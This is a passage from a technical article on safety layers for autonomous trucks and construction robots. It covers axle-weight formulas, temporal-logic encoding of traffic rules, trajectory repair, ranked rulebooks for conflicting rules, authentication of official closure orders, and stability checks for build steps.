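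$$W = 500\left[\frac{LN}{N-1} + 12N + 36\right]$$

$W$ is the maximum permitted weight in pounds, rounded to the nearest 500. $L$ is the distance in feet between the first and last axles in the group, and $N$ is the number of axles.

Suppose the heavy truck in the running example weighs 78,000 pounds and has five axles spread over 43 feet. The limit is

$$500\left[\frac{43 \times 5}{4} + 60 + 36\right] = 74{,}875,$$

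which rounds to 75,000 pounds. The truck is 2,000 pounds below the limit for total weight and 3,000 pounds above the limit from the formula. A safety layer that compared only the total with 80,000 would miss the violation.

Five axles form ten groups of two or more adjacent axles, and each group has to pass. Suppose the rear four axles of this truck are two tandems, with 33,000 pounds on each tandem and 31 feet from the first of these four axles to the last. Each tandem is within its own limit of 34,000 pounds. But together they carry 66,000 pounds, and the formula allows only 62,500 for four axles over 31 feet.

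The yard could remove a beam or use a longer truck. Five axles spread across 48 feet may carry 78,000 pounds. Many trailers have rear axles that slide along the frame, so the axle spacing can change between trips with the same trailer.

The statute has exceptions, and a safety layer that omits them will veto legal loads. Two consecutive tandems may carry 34,000 pounds each if their first and last axles are at least 36 feet apart. At exactly 36 feet, this allows 68,000 pounds in total, while the formula allows 66,000. The heavy truck's tandems are too close together to qualify. A truck that runs mainly on natural gas or battery power may carry up to 2,000 extra pounds on its power unit, with a maximum total weight of 82,000 pounds. Some states keep higher limits that predate the federal ones. States can also issue permits for overweight loads that are indivisible, such as a single beam. A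 stack of beams doesn't qualify because the yard can remove one.

A truck that passes the formula may still be barred from the old bridge on the short road. States set the rules away from the Interstates, and a bridge in poor condition can have a posted limit far below any the formula gives. The safety layer has to check the posted limit separately.

### Writing a manoeuvre rule as a formula

A rule such as "keep to the speed limit" applies at every moment of a planned movement. Engineers write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. Signal temporal logic is a version for measured quantities such as speed and distance. With a limit of 55 mph, the rule becomes

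$$G(v \le 55),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $G$, for "globally", means always.

The notation also gives each plan a score called robustness, which is positive if the plan satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. If a truck plans to drive at 52, 54 and then 57 mph where the limit is 55 mph, its margins below that limit are 3, 1 and −2 mph. The robustness for an "always" rule is the smallest margin, so this plan scores −2 because it exceeds the limit by 2 mph at its fastest.

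Longer rules combine scores in the same way. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. "Not" reverses the sign. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of those two.

A robustness of −2 could mean that the truck would speed for one second or for ten minutes. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing. Their planner is meant for situations where a vehicle cannot obey every rule and has to rank them.

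Rules about other vehicles need more conditions. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use formulas that earlier researchers derived from German traffic law. (Lin and Althoff, two of the four researchers, later worked on SanDRA, the checker for a language model's driving decisions.) Slightly simplified, the rule on following distance is

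$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{behind} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut in} \Rightarrow \text{gap} \ge d_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some time in the last three seconds". A vehicle must keep a safe gap from the one ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle cut in within the last three seconds. Without that exception, the safety layer would flag a truck for a violation whenever a car cut in too close ahead of it.

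The safe gap depends on the truck. One common definition is the distance that lets the rear vehicle stop without a collision if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. When both travel at speed $v$ and the front vehicle has the stronger brakes, that distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{front}}},$$

where $t$ is the rear vehicle's reaction time and the two values of $a$ are the braking rates. At 25 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a car in front that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a truck that brakes at 5 needs a gap of about 36 metres. If a heavier load or worn brakes lower its rate to 4, it needs about 52.

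At a stop sign with no traffic light, the stop-line rule allows a vehicle to cross the line only after it has stood still behind it for a set time, which Lin and colleagues put at three seconds. To check this rule, a monitor needs the vehicle's past speed as well as its present speed, because a truck can roll slowly over the line whether or not it stopped first.

### Moving one point in the plan

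In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a safety layer that monitors traffic laws written as formulas and corrects the plan when a violation is near. They added it to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and used formulas for Chinese traffic law. The layer sits between the module that plans the path and the module that operates the steering and brakes, so it needs no access to the inner workings of either.

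One of the formulas requires a car facing a red light to slow to less than 0.5 metres per second within three seconds if it is within two metres of the stop line or junction and is not turning right. Sun and colleagues work through a plan that breaks this rule. The plan lists the car's position every two seconds. At six seconds the car is 8.15 metres from the line. At eight seconds the light is red and the car is 0.75 metres past the line.

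REDriver calculates the robustness of the plan up to each point. The first four values are 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. Each is the distance to the line minus two metres, the distance at which the rule starts to apply. A threshold, $\theta$, sets how much margin the plan must keep. With $\theta = 10$, the point at six seconds is the first with too little margin.

REDriver then calculates a gradient for each variable, which measures how much the robustness would change if that variable changed slightly. The minimum and maximum in the ordinary definition have sharp corners where no gradient exists, so Sun and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. In the example, speed has almost no effect, while the distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5. The size of the correction is the missing margin divided by the gradient:

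$$\delta = \frac{\theta - \rho}{D} = \frac{10 - 6.15}{0.5} = 7.7 \text{ metres}.$$

REDriver moves the car's planned position at the six-second mark back by 7.7 metres, which raises the robustness up to that point to 13.85, and then passes the plan on. If a correction lowers the robustness, REDriver keeps halving the correction until the robustness improves.

The corrected plan is still unlawful as a whole, because its last point remains 0.75 metres past the line. To reach that point, the car would have to average 8.3 metres per second over the final two seconds, faster than any speed in the original plan. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and do not adjust the other variables to match the correction. The method works because Apollo keeps producing new plans and REDriver corrects each one, so the car follows only the first part of each plan. A fleet that sent a complete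 manoeuvre as one command would not be protected by these repeated corrections.

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a driving simulator, on scenarios that an earlier tool, LawBreaker, had generated to make Apollo break the law. They ran each setup 100 times. The table gives the number of runs in which a car running Apollo 7.0 obeyed the traffic-light rules.

| Scenario | Apollo alone | REDriver, θ = 0 | REDriver, best θ | REDriver, θ = 1.0 |
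|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

At the first two junctions, the best thresholds nearly eliminated the violations. At the T-junction, traffic was heavy, and Apollo often issued an emergency stop, which overrides the planned path and any correction to it. The car still broke the law in almost half the runs there.

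Many of the original violations were failures to move. Apollo hesitated at green lights, which the formula counts as an offence. With REDriver, the average trip at the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. REDriver was therefore making the car move forward as often as it held it back, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how well it would perform if its only task were to refuse dangerous commands.

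The best thresholds also come from the same scenarios as the results. An operator who had to choose $\theta$ in advance would probably do somewhat worse, though at both of the easier junctions any value from 0.2 to 0.9 gave at least 85 lawful runs. At 1.0 performance collapsed, and REDriver changed 17% of plans at the first junction, 43% at the second and 52% at the third, up from between 2.5% and 9%. Sun and colleagues explain that many lawful plans score exactly 1. Their coding of the lights probably contributes. Green is 1 and red is 2, so close to a junction the red-light rule can score 1 simply because the light is green. The score then treats a difference between two colour codes as equivalent to a margin in metres.

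The calculation took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, or about 4% to 6% of the time Apollo needed to produce a plan.

Sun and colleagues counted a law as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half the runs. By that standard, REDriver enforced every law that the simulator could represent. The simulator could not represent several others, including those on turn signals and fog lights, because the simulated car did not respond to the relevant commands. The tests also assumed accurate sensor data.

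### Finding a lawful plan, or showing that none exists

Lin and colleagues use a more thorough repair method that keeps as much of the original plan as possible, replaces the rest, and checks the new plan against the rule before the car uses it. The method combines the reachability analysis that SanDRA also uses with a satisfiability solver, a program that finds which statements must be true for a formula to hold.

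For the stop-line rule, the method works like this:

1. A monitor finds the first moment at which the plan breaks the rule. In one recorded case this was step 15 of a plan with steps of 0.2 seconds, or three seconds ahead.
2. The solver has five statements, any one of which would satisfy the rule. They include "the stop line stays in front of the car", "there is no stop sign" and "the car has already waited".
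3. It tries them in order, starting with the one that seems easiest to change. Here robustness is the share of 1,500 simulated futures in which a statement holds or fails, so it always lies between −1 and 1 and avoids REDriver's mixture of units. "There is no stop sign" scored −1, since no way of driving removes a sign.
4. For the chosen statement, the method works out the last moment at which the car could still comply by braking, accelerating, steering or holding its speed. The first statement the solver chose was about the past, which no manoeuvre can change, so the solver moved on to keeping the line in front. The car could wait until step 12 and then brake.
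5. Reachability analysis calculates which states the car could reach from there while obeying the rule. If there are none, the solver tries another statement.
6. An optimiser finds a smooth path through those states, and the monitor tests it once more.

If every statement fails, the vehicle needs a fail-safe plan or one that breaks the rule as little as possible. The failure is still useful to a fleet because the safety layer can report to the planner that it searched for a lawful version of the command and found none. The failed search does not prove that no lawful version exists, because step 4 considers only a few standard manoeuvres to save time and can miss a repair.

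Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenes in which a real driver had broken a rule, taken from drone recordings of German roads. They compared it with two methods that replan the whole movement. The success rates below cover all the scenes, but the times come from one example of each kind.

| Rule broken | Success: repair | Success: optimisation | Success: sampling | Time: repair | Time: optimisation | Time: sampling |
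|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 127 ms | 1,708 ms | 1,408 ms |
| Stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% | 88 ms | 699 ms | 218 ms |
| Priority at a junction | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 193 ms | 2,401 ms | 1,812 ms |

On highways, all three methods nearly always found a lawful plan, but repair was faster. At junctions, repair also succeeded more often. Part of that gap comes from how Lin and colleagues set up the comparison. The optimisation method needs simple shapes, so they enlarged the area where two vehicles' paths cross, which left no solution in two-thirds of the priority cases. The method's slowness is less surprising because, as Halder and colleagues point out, methods of this type turn the minimum and maximum into many yes-or-no variables, and computing time can grow exponentially with their number.

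A repair time of 193 milliseconds is close to the limit for a moving vehicle. Lin and colleagues replanned every 200 milliseconds in their tests with a real car. Their software was written in Python and ran on a single thread, so it could be made faster.

REDriver's 2 milliseconds and the 88 to 193 milliseconds of Lin and colleagues' repair method are times for different tasks. REDriver moves a single point and relies on the next plan to fix what remains, whereas the repair method produces a complete path and verifies it. The success rates aren't comparable either, since one counts lawful simulated trips and the other counts four-second plans. Both methods were developed for cars. A loaded truck brakes and turns more slowly, so its last moment to comply would come earlier, and some plans that could be repaired for a car could not be repaired for a truck.

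### What tests in 2025 and 2026 add

Newer tests are a reason to treat the older pass rates with caution. *ROMAN* (2026), a tool that searches for situations in which a driving system breaks Chinese traffic law, found violations of more clauses than LawBreaker did on four types of road. REDriver's results cover only the violations that LawBreaker could provoke, so a car that passed 99 runs out of 100 at one junction may still break laws that those runs didn't test.

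*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested 20 automated driving systems in vehicles on real roads, with software adding virtual traffic around them. An onboard monitor compared each vehicle's path with the legal conditions for that situation, and experts confirmed the violations it reported. The two most common kinds of failure were misunderstanding who had the right of way and breaking the rules on road markings.

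Trajectory repair also did worst on priority, at 75%. Obeying the priority rule requires predicting another vehicle's movements as well as knowing the law, and an error in either is enough to cause a violation. Road markings are a simpler problem for a safety layer. A solid line may forbid a truck to enter a lane that is empty and wide enough, and a monitor that tests only for collisions would not reject the manoeuvre.

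Some of the new methods are better suited to offline use than to running in the vehicle. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, represent a highway as a small grid and write rules about which vehicle is in front of, behind or beside another. Their software can search through the possible movements when vehicles overtake or trucks drive in a convoy. They propose it for tasks such as generating test cases, which a fleet operator could then run against the safety layer.

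### Words that have no number

Many words in traffic law cannot be put directly into a formula. California, for example, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A programmer has to replace such a phrase with something measurable. The German speed rules that Lin and colleagues use include one such substitute, a speed limit based on how far the vehicle can see.

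Suppose fog cuts visibility to 60 metres, a truck needs one second to react, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It can stop within the distance it sees only if

$$v + \frac{v^2}{10} \le 60,$$

which gives a top speed of 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. If a wet road halves its braking, the top speed is 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. This is a sound minimum condition. A court could still find 34 mph unreasonable past a school at closing time, and the formula has no term for that.

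Every substitution of this kind adds numbers that are not in the law. Sun and colleagues say that they chose constants such as the two metres and three seconds in the red-light rule to reduce vagueness, and that users can change them. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) stress that lawyers should confirm that such thresholds are defensible. Robustness helps a little, because a fleet operator unsure whether a court would require a gap of 40 metres or 50 can demand a positive margin on the stricter reading and accept some false vetoes.

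Translating a rule into a formula can also change its meaning. Chinese law allows a car to turn right at a red light if it does not obstruct anyone. Sun and colleagues' formula requires the car to be moving at more than 0.5 metres per second within two seconds if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres. A cautious truck that waited would therefore violate the formula while obeying the law.

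*AutoMT* (2025), a similar case, uses language models to turn traffic rules into tests of the form "if the scene changes like this, the car should respond like that". Human raters agreed with more than 93% of the tests drawn from German and Californian rules. In one of the exceptions, a German rule against exceeding the limit on a sign became a test requiring the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign is added, even if it is already driving at 40 km/h. An error rate of a few percent is acceptable in a testing tool whose results people review, but in a safety layer, each mistranslated rule would cause the same false or missed veto on every truck in the fleet.

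Traffic rules also change at borders. The Chinese formula lets a car turn right on red without stopping first, whereas most US states require a full stop and New York City generally forbids the turn. A fleet that crosses state lines needs a set of formulas for each jurisdiction and a reliable way to tell which set applies. Lin and colleagues' method would need more than new formulas, because its robustness scores come from models trained on recordings of German traffic. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental alternative in which software looks up the local law and a language model interprets it for the planner. This may help a planner avoid bad commands, but it would be hard to trust as the final test before a veto because nobody can check the model's interpretation of the law in advance.

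### Certain and predicted violations

Some violations follow directly from known facts. If the weight limit is 75,000 pounds and the truck's sensors read 78,000 with an error of at most 1,000, the truck weighs at least 77,000 pounds and is over the limit. The threshold for such violations should be zero, so that any excess leads to a veto.

A reading of 74,600 is harder to judge because the true weight could be anywhere from 73,600 to 75,600, so the truck may or may not be legal. Before departure, the best response is to weigh the truck again, for instance on the yard's scale. On the road, the truck may have to decide with the information it has. Most predictions about other drivers are uncertain in the same way.

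For these cases the threshold can be a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the command would break the law, $C_m$ the cost of a missed veto and $C_f$ the cost of a false one. Refusing is the better choice when $p\,C_m$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_f$, which means when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If sending an overweight truck over a bridge would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the safety layer should refuse the route when the chance that the truck exceeds the bridge's weight limit is above 1%. That threshold would be too low for hard braking on a highway, where wrongly refusing the command can cause a crash. If allowing illegal braking is only four times as bad as refusing lawful braking, the threshold rises to 20%.

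Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. According to a study that the California Assembly cites, 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. The study's figure doesn't show how many followed a false alarm, and the vehicles were mostly cars. In 2023 federal regulators investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case the next year after a software recall.

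*ProbGuard* (2025) applies a probability threshold to driving. It encodes traffic laws so that software can estimate the chance of a future violation from the vehicle's present state, and it uses that estimate to decide whether to step in. REDriver's $\theta$ serves a similar purpose, but it is a margin instead of a probability. A margin is easier to calculate, but when it was set without regard to the scale of the scores, lawful runs at one junction fell from 96 to 35.

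A violation that seems certain from the map is only as certain as the map. Suppose the map shows no special limit on the old bridge, but the truck's camera reads a low weight limit on a sign. Suppose also that one map entry in 200 is out of date in this way, and that the camera wrongly reports a low limit at one bridge in 50. If the camera reads an actual sign correctly 98% of the time, the chance that the limit is real is

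$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.98}{0.005 \times 0.98 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.20.$$

The camera is probably wrong, but a 20% chance that it is right is far above the 1% threshold for the bridge, so the truck should not cross until someone has checked.

Dirt, snow or deliberate tampering can make a sign unreadable or misleading. Manas and colleagues note that small changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. They also describe conformal prediction, which makes a sign reader return a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 99%, as long as the new images resemble those used to calibrate it. If a muddy sign could show 8, 18 or 28 tons, the safety layer can apply the 8-ton limit and ask the planner or a remote operator for the official figure. The guarantee may not hold for a sign covered in a way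 the calibration images never included, so the safety layer should treat a blank or unfamiliar reading at a known bridge as missing information, not as the absence of a limit.

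## When traffic rules conflict

A safety layer cannot simply refuse every unlawful command, because obeying one rule sometimes means breaking another or creating a danger. Suppose the heavy truck comes up behind a broken-down van that fills the lane, with a solid line between the lane and oncoming traffic. The truck must either cross the line or block the road until someone tows the van. In another case, a police officer may wave the truck through a red light. At a railway crossing, the traffic ahead may stop while the trailer is still on the tracks. If the truck can clear the rails only by rolling over a stop line, a safety layer that refuses every unlawful command would keep the trailer in the path of a train.

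A truck that refuses a command may still break the law, because stopping in a traffic lane can be an offence. When a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a lane in California, the manufacturer must now report whether the vehicle stopped on rail tracks, according to the California Assembly.

### Ranking the rules

One solution is to rank the rules and choose the plan that does best on the most important ones. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and call such a ranking a rulebook (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019).

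In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number. Zero means the outcome complies, and a higher number means a worse violation. The way violations are scored affects how the car drives. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit for a second cannot lower its score by slowing down afterwards. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner lowers it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the energy transferred to the body, so that a car brakes even when it cannot stop in time.

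Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $y$ breaks more badly. In one example, a car beside a double solid line is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses the line.

A rulebook may leave some rules unranked against each other. If it doesn't rank keeping clear of obstacles against staying in lane, the software may choose either a plan that passes too close to an obstacle or one that crosses the lane line. This freedom is useful for planning but can be a problem for refusing commands, because one truck could accept a command that another refuses. Manas and colleagues describe a variant that sorts the rules into classes and ranks the classes, so that any two rules can be compared.

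### Three plans behind the van

When the rules form a single list, the comparison between plans is lexicographic, like alphabetical order. The second rule matters only if two plans tie on the first. The best plan is the one with the lexicographic minimum violation.

Suppose the van's driver is standing beside it and the truck has three plans. The rules, in order of importance, are to keep a safe distance from people and vehicles, not to block the road, and not to cross the solid line. The last column shows each plan's total violation score, with 10 points for each metre short of the safe distance, one for each minute blocking the road, and one for each second over the line.

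| Plan | Safe distance: metres short | Blocking: minutes stopped | Solid line: seconds across | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cross the line when the road is clear | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Wait for a tow truck | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under the lexicographic comparison, squeezing past loses on the first rule. The other two plans tie on that rule, and crossing the line wins on the second because the truck blocks the road for less time. Under the weighted sum, the plan that brings the truck too close to the driver wins instead.

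Raising the weight on distance above 30 points per metre would fix this case, because crossing the line would then have the lowest sum. But if squeezing past left the truck only 0.1 metres short, the weight would have to be above 90. Whatever the weight, squeezing past will have the lowest sum if the shortfall is small enough.

The lexicographic result depends just as heavily on the order. If the solid line ranks above blocking the road, the truck waits 40 minutes.

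### Making the comparison practical

A strict ranking can also give too much importance to tiny differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, where lower scores are better, one plan scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next, while another scores 3.006 and 2. The first plan is chosen because it is 0.001 better on the top rule, even though it is much worse on the second. Their planner therefore sorts violations into levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as a higher one.

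With a limited number of levels, the planner can pack all the violations into one whole number without losing the ranking. Halder and colleagues' example is also a car behind a broken-down vehicle. The rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order. The score is

$$s = 32c + 4p + l,$$

where $c$ is 0 or 1 for a collision, $p$ runs from 0 to 6 for lack of progress and $l$ from 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. The two lower rules can add at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5. Staying in the lane and making little progress scores 20, and a plan with a collision scores 48.

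The usual method optimises one rule at a time and uses each result as a constraint on the next. Halder and colleagues compared it with their own planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenes with 12 ranked rules. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, against 4.9 seconds for the usual method, which found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. When both succeeded, their plans were almost equally good. Both methods searched by random sampling, so neither could guarantee the best plan, and the sampling may partly explain the usual method's failures. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested their planner on a real vehicle.

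Their two sets of rules also lead to different actions around the van. The small example ranks progress above staying in lane, so the car passes. In the list of 12, staying in lane is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last, so a car applying that list literally would wait.

### When the outcome is uncertain

The original rulebook compares known outcomes, but a truck has to choose before it knows whether a car will come round the bend. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. A plan's score on the rule is

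$$\max(\rho - \gamma,\, 0),$$

where $\rho$ is the risk and $\gamma$ is how much of it the operator accepts. The risk can be the average violation, the worst case, or a level that the violation will stay within with a chosen probability. Plans within the threshold tie, and lower rules decide between them.

Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows, because they think it is letting them cross. The severity of a collision is the square of the impact speed.

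| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Average severity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed but move 1 metre out of lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

On average, slowing gently is almost eight times as bad as keeping the same speed, but it is better in the worst case. If the operator accepts a collision risk of one in 1,000, the car keeps its speed. If the operator sets a stricter limit and tolerates no collisions, the car stops or moves over, depending on whether the lane rule allows a deviation of one metre. The rules and their order are the same in all these cases.

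The example uses invented probabilities and has no oncoming traffic. In the incident in Romania that prompted it, however, a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

Wongpiromsarn also proves that preferences under this method cannot be circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. If the chosen plan has a worse risk score than an alternative on one rule, it must have some chance of doing better on another rule that is not lower in rank. An investigator could look for that advantage in the truck's log.

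### Strict veto or ranked exceptions

Some conflicts disappear once the safety layer includes the law's exceptions; without them, it will veto lawful commands. Texas, for example, lets a driver move left of the centre of the road when an obstruction makes it necessary, provided the driver yields to oncoming traffic. States differ on whether such an exception covers a solid line. Traffic codes also generally give a police officer's directions priority over a traffic signal.

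The legal defence of necessity can excuse a violation even when the traffic code lists no exception for it. Broadly, the violation must have prevented a greater harm, there must have been no reasonable lawful alternative, and the person must not have created the danger. Courts apply these conditions afterwards, so they give a machine little guidance at the time. But the defence would be a poor excuse for sending a truck over a weak bridge to save time when a longer road was available.

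The argument for a strict veto is that people can predict and check it. Engineers can test each rule before the truck leaves the yard, and an auditor can see from the log whether the truck broke one. A strict veto also prevents a company from making exceptions for convenience. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. If a company ranked keeping up with traffic above the speed limit, its trucks would routinely speed there.

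The argument for ranked exceptions is that stopping rigidly can be more dangerous than committing a minor violation, as it would be on the railway tracks. Halder and colleagues add that listing every conflict in advance is often impractical.

Behind the van, a strict veto leaves the truck blocking the lane as well. Other drivers then have to pass both vehicles, which keeps them in the oncoming lane for longer. Crossing the line may be safer, but only if the truck can see far enough. Suppose the truck has to travel 40 metres at 5 metres per second while partly over the line. This takes 8 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 25 metres per second covers 200 metres. The truck therefore needs at least 240 metres of clear road, plus a margin. On a straight road with a view of 400 metres, the ranked exception is better. If a bend cuts the view to 150 metres, the truck should wait, as the strict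 veto requires.

The best arrangement is probably a strict veto with a short list of tested exceptions, each with conditions such as a stationary obstacle and a measured stretch of clear road. A person can decide the remaining cases. Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve each deliberate violation, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused, and German law gives a human supervisor a similar role. There is time to request approval behind the van but there may not be on the tracks, so that exception has to be on the list already.

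### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate and let developers settle whatever remains open. A shared rulebook could cover the rules that most places have in common, and each state could refine it. A new rule is certain to preserve the existing preferences only if it has the lowest priority.

An example from Censi and colleagues shows why developers should not set the order of the rules alone. A car must hit either an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane. Staying may well be right here, but the ranking considers blame before harm. Applied strictly, it would make a truck accept a severe crash caused by another driver to avoid a slight one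 that was the truck's fault. That order suits a company worried about liability, but the public may want the least injury.

A legislature has the best claim to settle such questions of value, but it is too slow to adjust distances and probabilities as evidence arrives, which a regulator can do. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator's rulebook could be used to judge outcomes after the event, while the designer adds risk measures for planning. In the pedestrian example, however, those measures changed which plan was chosen even though the order of the rules stayed the same. A regulator that sets only the order would therefore leave much of the decision to the developer, so it should also review the thresholds for the most important rules.

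### Orders from officials

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to lawfully override the planner's route by sending manufacturers an emergency geofencing message, according to CalMatters. The statute lets an official identify the closed area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The message must also state how long the closure will last, and the official can extend that period, according to the text on FindLaw.

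The two-minute limit for manufacturers applies only to sending the instruction. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its draft after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute. The final definition requires a manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A loaded truck in heavy traffic may need much longer than two minutes to get out. The DMV can still restrict or suspend a permit if vehicles violate the closure.

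Such a message overrides a route into the area, but its definition does not suspend red lights, and it does not change how much weight a bridge can hold. If the only way out is over a bridge too weak for the truck, the truck should stop somewhere safe while the manufacturer calls the official.

The truck also has to verify that the order is real. The statute allows "commonly available communication methods", and its definition of a message does not mention proof of identity. If those methods include email or text, a thief could forge a closure message to divert a valuable load onto a quiet road. Because the message goes to the manufacturer, the manufacturer has to verify that it came from an official, and the truck has to verify that the order it receives came from the manufacturer.

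Digital signatures could do both. The official's agency would sign each message with a secret key, and the manufacturer would check it with the matching public key. Any change to the message would make the check fail. Each message would also include a time and a serial number so that no one could reuse an old one. The manufacturer would then sign its own instruction to each truck. The agency and the manufacturer could exchange keys during set-up, since the statute gives a manufacturer 30 business days to supply an official with the information needed to start sending messages.

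The more harm a false order could do, the more proof a truck should have before obeying it. A truck can act on a partly verified road closure if it has a safe way round, because a false closure usually causes only a detour. It should have strong evidence before it does something normally unlawful, such as driving through a red light, which could kill someone if the order is false.

An officer directing traffic has no digital key to prove their identity to a truck. The truck can use its cameras to detect a uniform, a patrol car and a recognisable gesture, but a construction worker in a reflective jacket may look similar. If the identification is uncertain, the truck can stay where it is while a remote assistant views the scene and speaks to the officer. California now requires manufacturers to answer their emergency phone lines within 30 seconds, though even that could be too long if a trailer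 is on railway tracks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, before that rule took effect, dispatchers called the robotaxi company Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly.

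## Checking whether a build step leaves the structure standing

A truck can check most commands against written limits, but a construction robot's safety layer often has to calculate whether a build step is safe. Whether a beam stays where the robot puts it depends on the weights, supports and connections on site at that moment.

The safety layer has to test the structure that each build step would leave behind. A sound design can pass through stages that would collapse, so an engineer's approval of the finished building is not enough. The two halves of a stone arch, for example, hold each other up, and each half needs a prop until the last stone is in place. *Robotic manipulators as advanced manufacturing agents for laser-cut construction systems* (Wilcock and Iuorio, 2025) describes the same problem in thin shells made of interlocking panels. Designers usually make sure that the complete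 shell supports itself, but not that a half-built one does. Builders hold up unfinished work with temporary supports such as props and scaffolds, which often block a robot arm's path. Removing a support is also a build step, so the safety layer has to test that too.

Researchers have developed most of these tests on toy bricks, laboratory blocks and small panels. A 500-kilogram beam balances by the same physics, but a building site has many dangers that are absent when working with toy bricks.

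### Is the weight over the supports?

The simplest test uses the support polygon, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the places where an object touches what is underneath it. The object stays upright if its centre of gravity is directly above that area, and tips over otherwise.

*ScaffoldM3C* (Sznaier Camps, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the stability of brick structures that a model plans from a text description or a picture. A block passes if it rests on the ground or its centre is above the support polygon formed by the blocks directly beneath it. The calculation needs only shapes and positions, so it takes almost no time.

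The test can miss a collapse because it checks only the new block, not its effect on the blocks below. Suppose a robot stacks three equal blocks, each 1 metre long, and sets each one 0.4 metres to the right of the one below. Each upper block passes the test because its centre is 0.1 metres inside the edge of the block beneath it. But the top two blocks' combined centre of gravity is 0.6 metres to the right of the bottom block's centre, which puts it 0.1 metres past the bottom block's edge, so the pair falls off.

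The test can also rule out a step that would leave the structure standing. A beam can overhang a long way if another beam weighs down its inner end, and a toy brick can stick out with nothing beneath it because the studs grip it. The support polygon doesn't account for the counterweight or the grip. To handle these cases, a safety layer has to account for the forces on every part.

### Searching for forces that balance

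A structure is in static equilibrium when the forces and turning moments on every part cancel out. Rigid-block equilibrium, a method that engineers use for masonry, treats each part as a solid block that cannot bend or break. Software then searches for a set of forces at the contacts between blocks. For every block, these forces have to balance the weight $W$:

$$\sum_k F_k + W = 0, \qquad \sum_k r_k \times F_k + r_W \times W = 0.$$

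The first equation keeps the block from moving off in any direction, and the second keeps it from turning. Each $r$ is the position at which a force acts. Every contact $k$ also has two limits:

$$n_k \ge 0, \qquad |t_k| \le \mu\, n_k.$$

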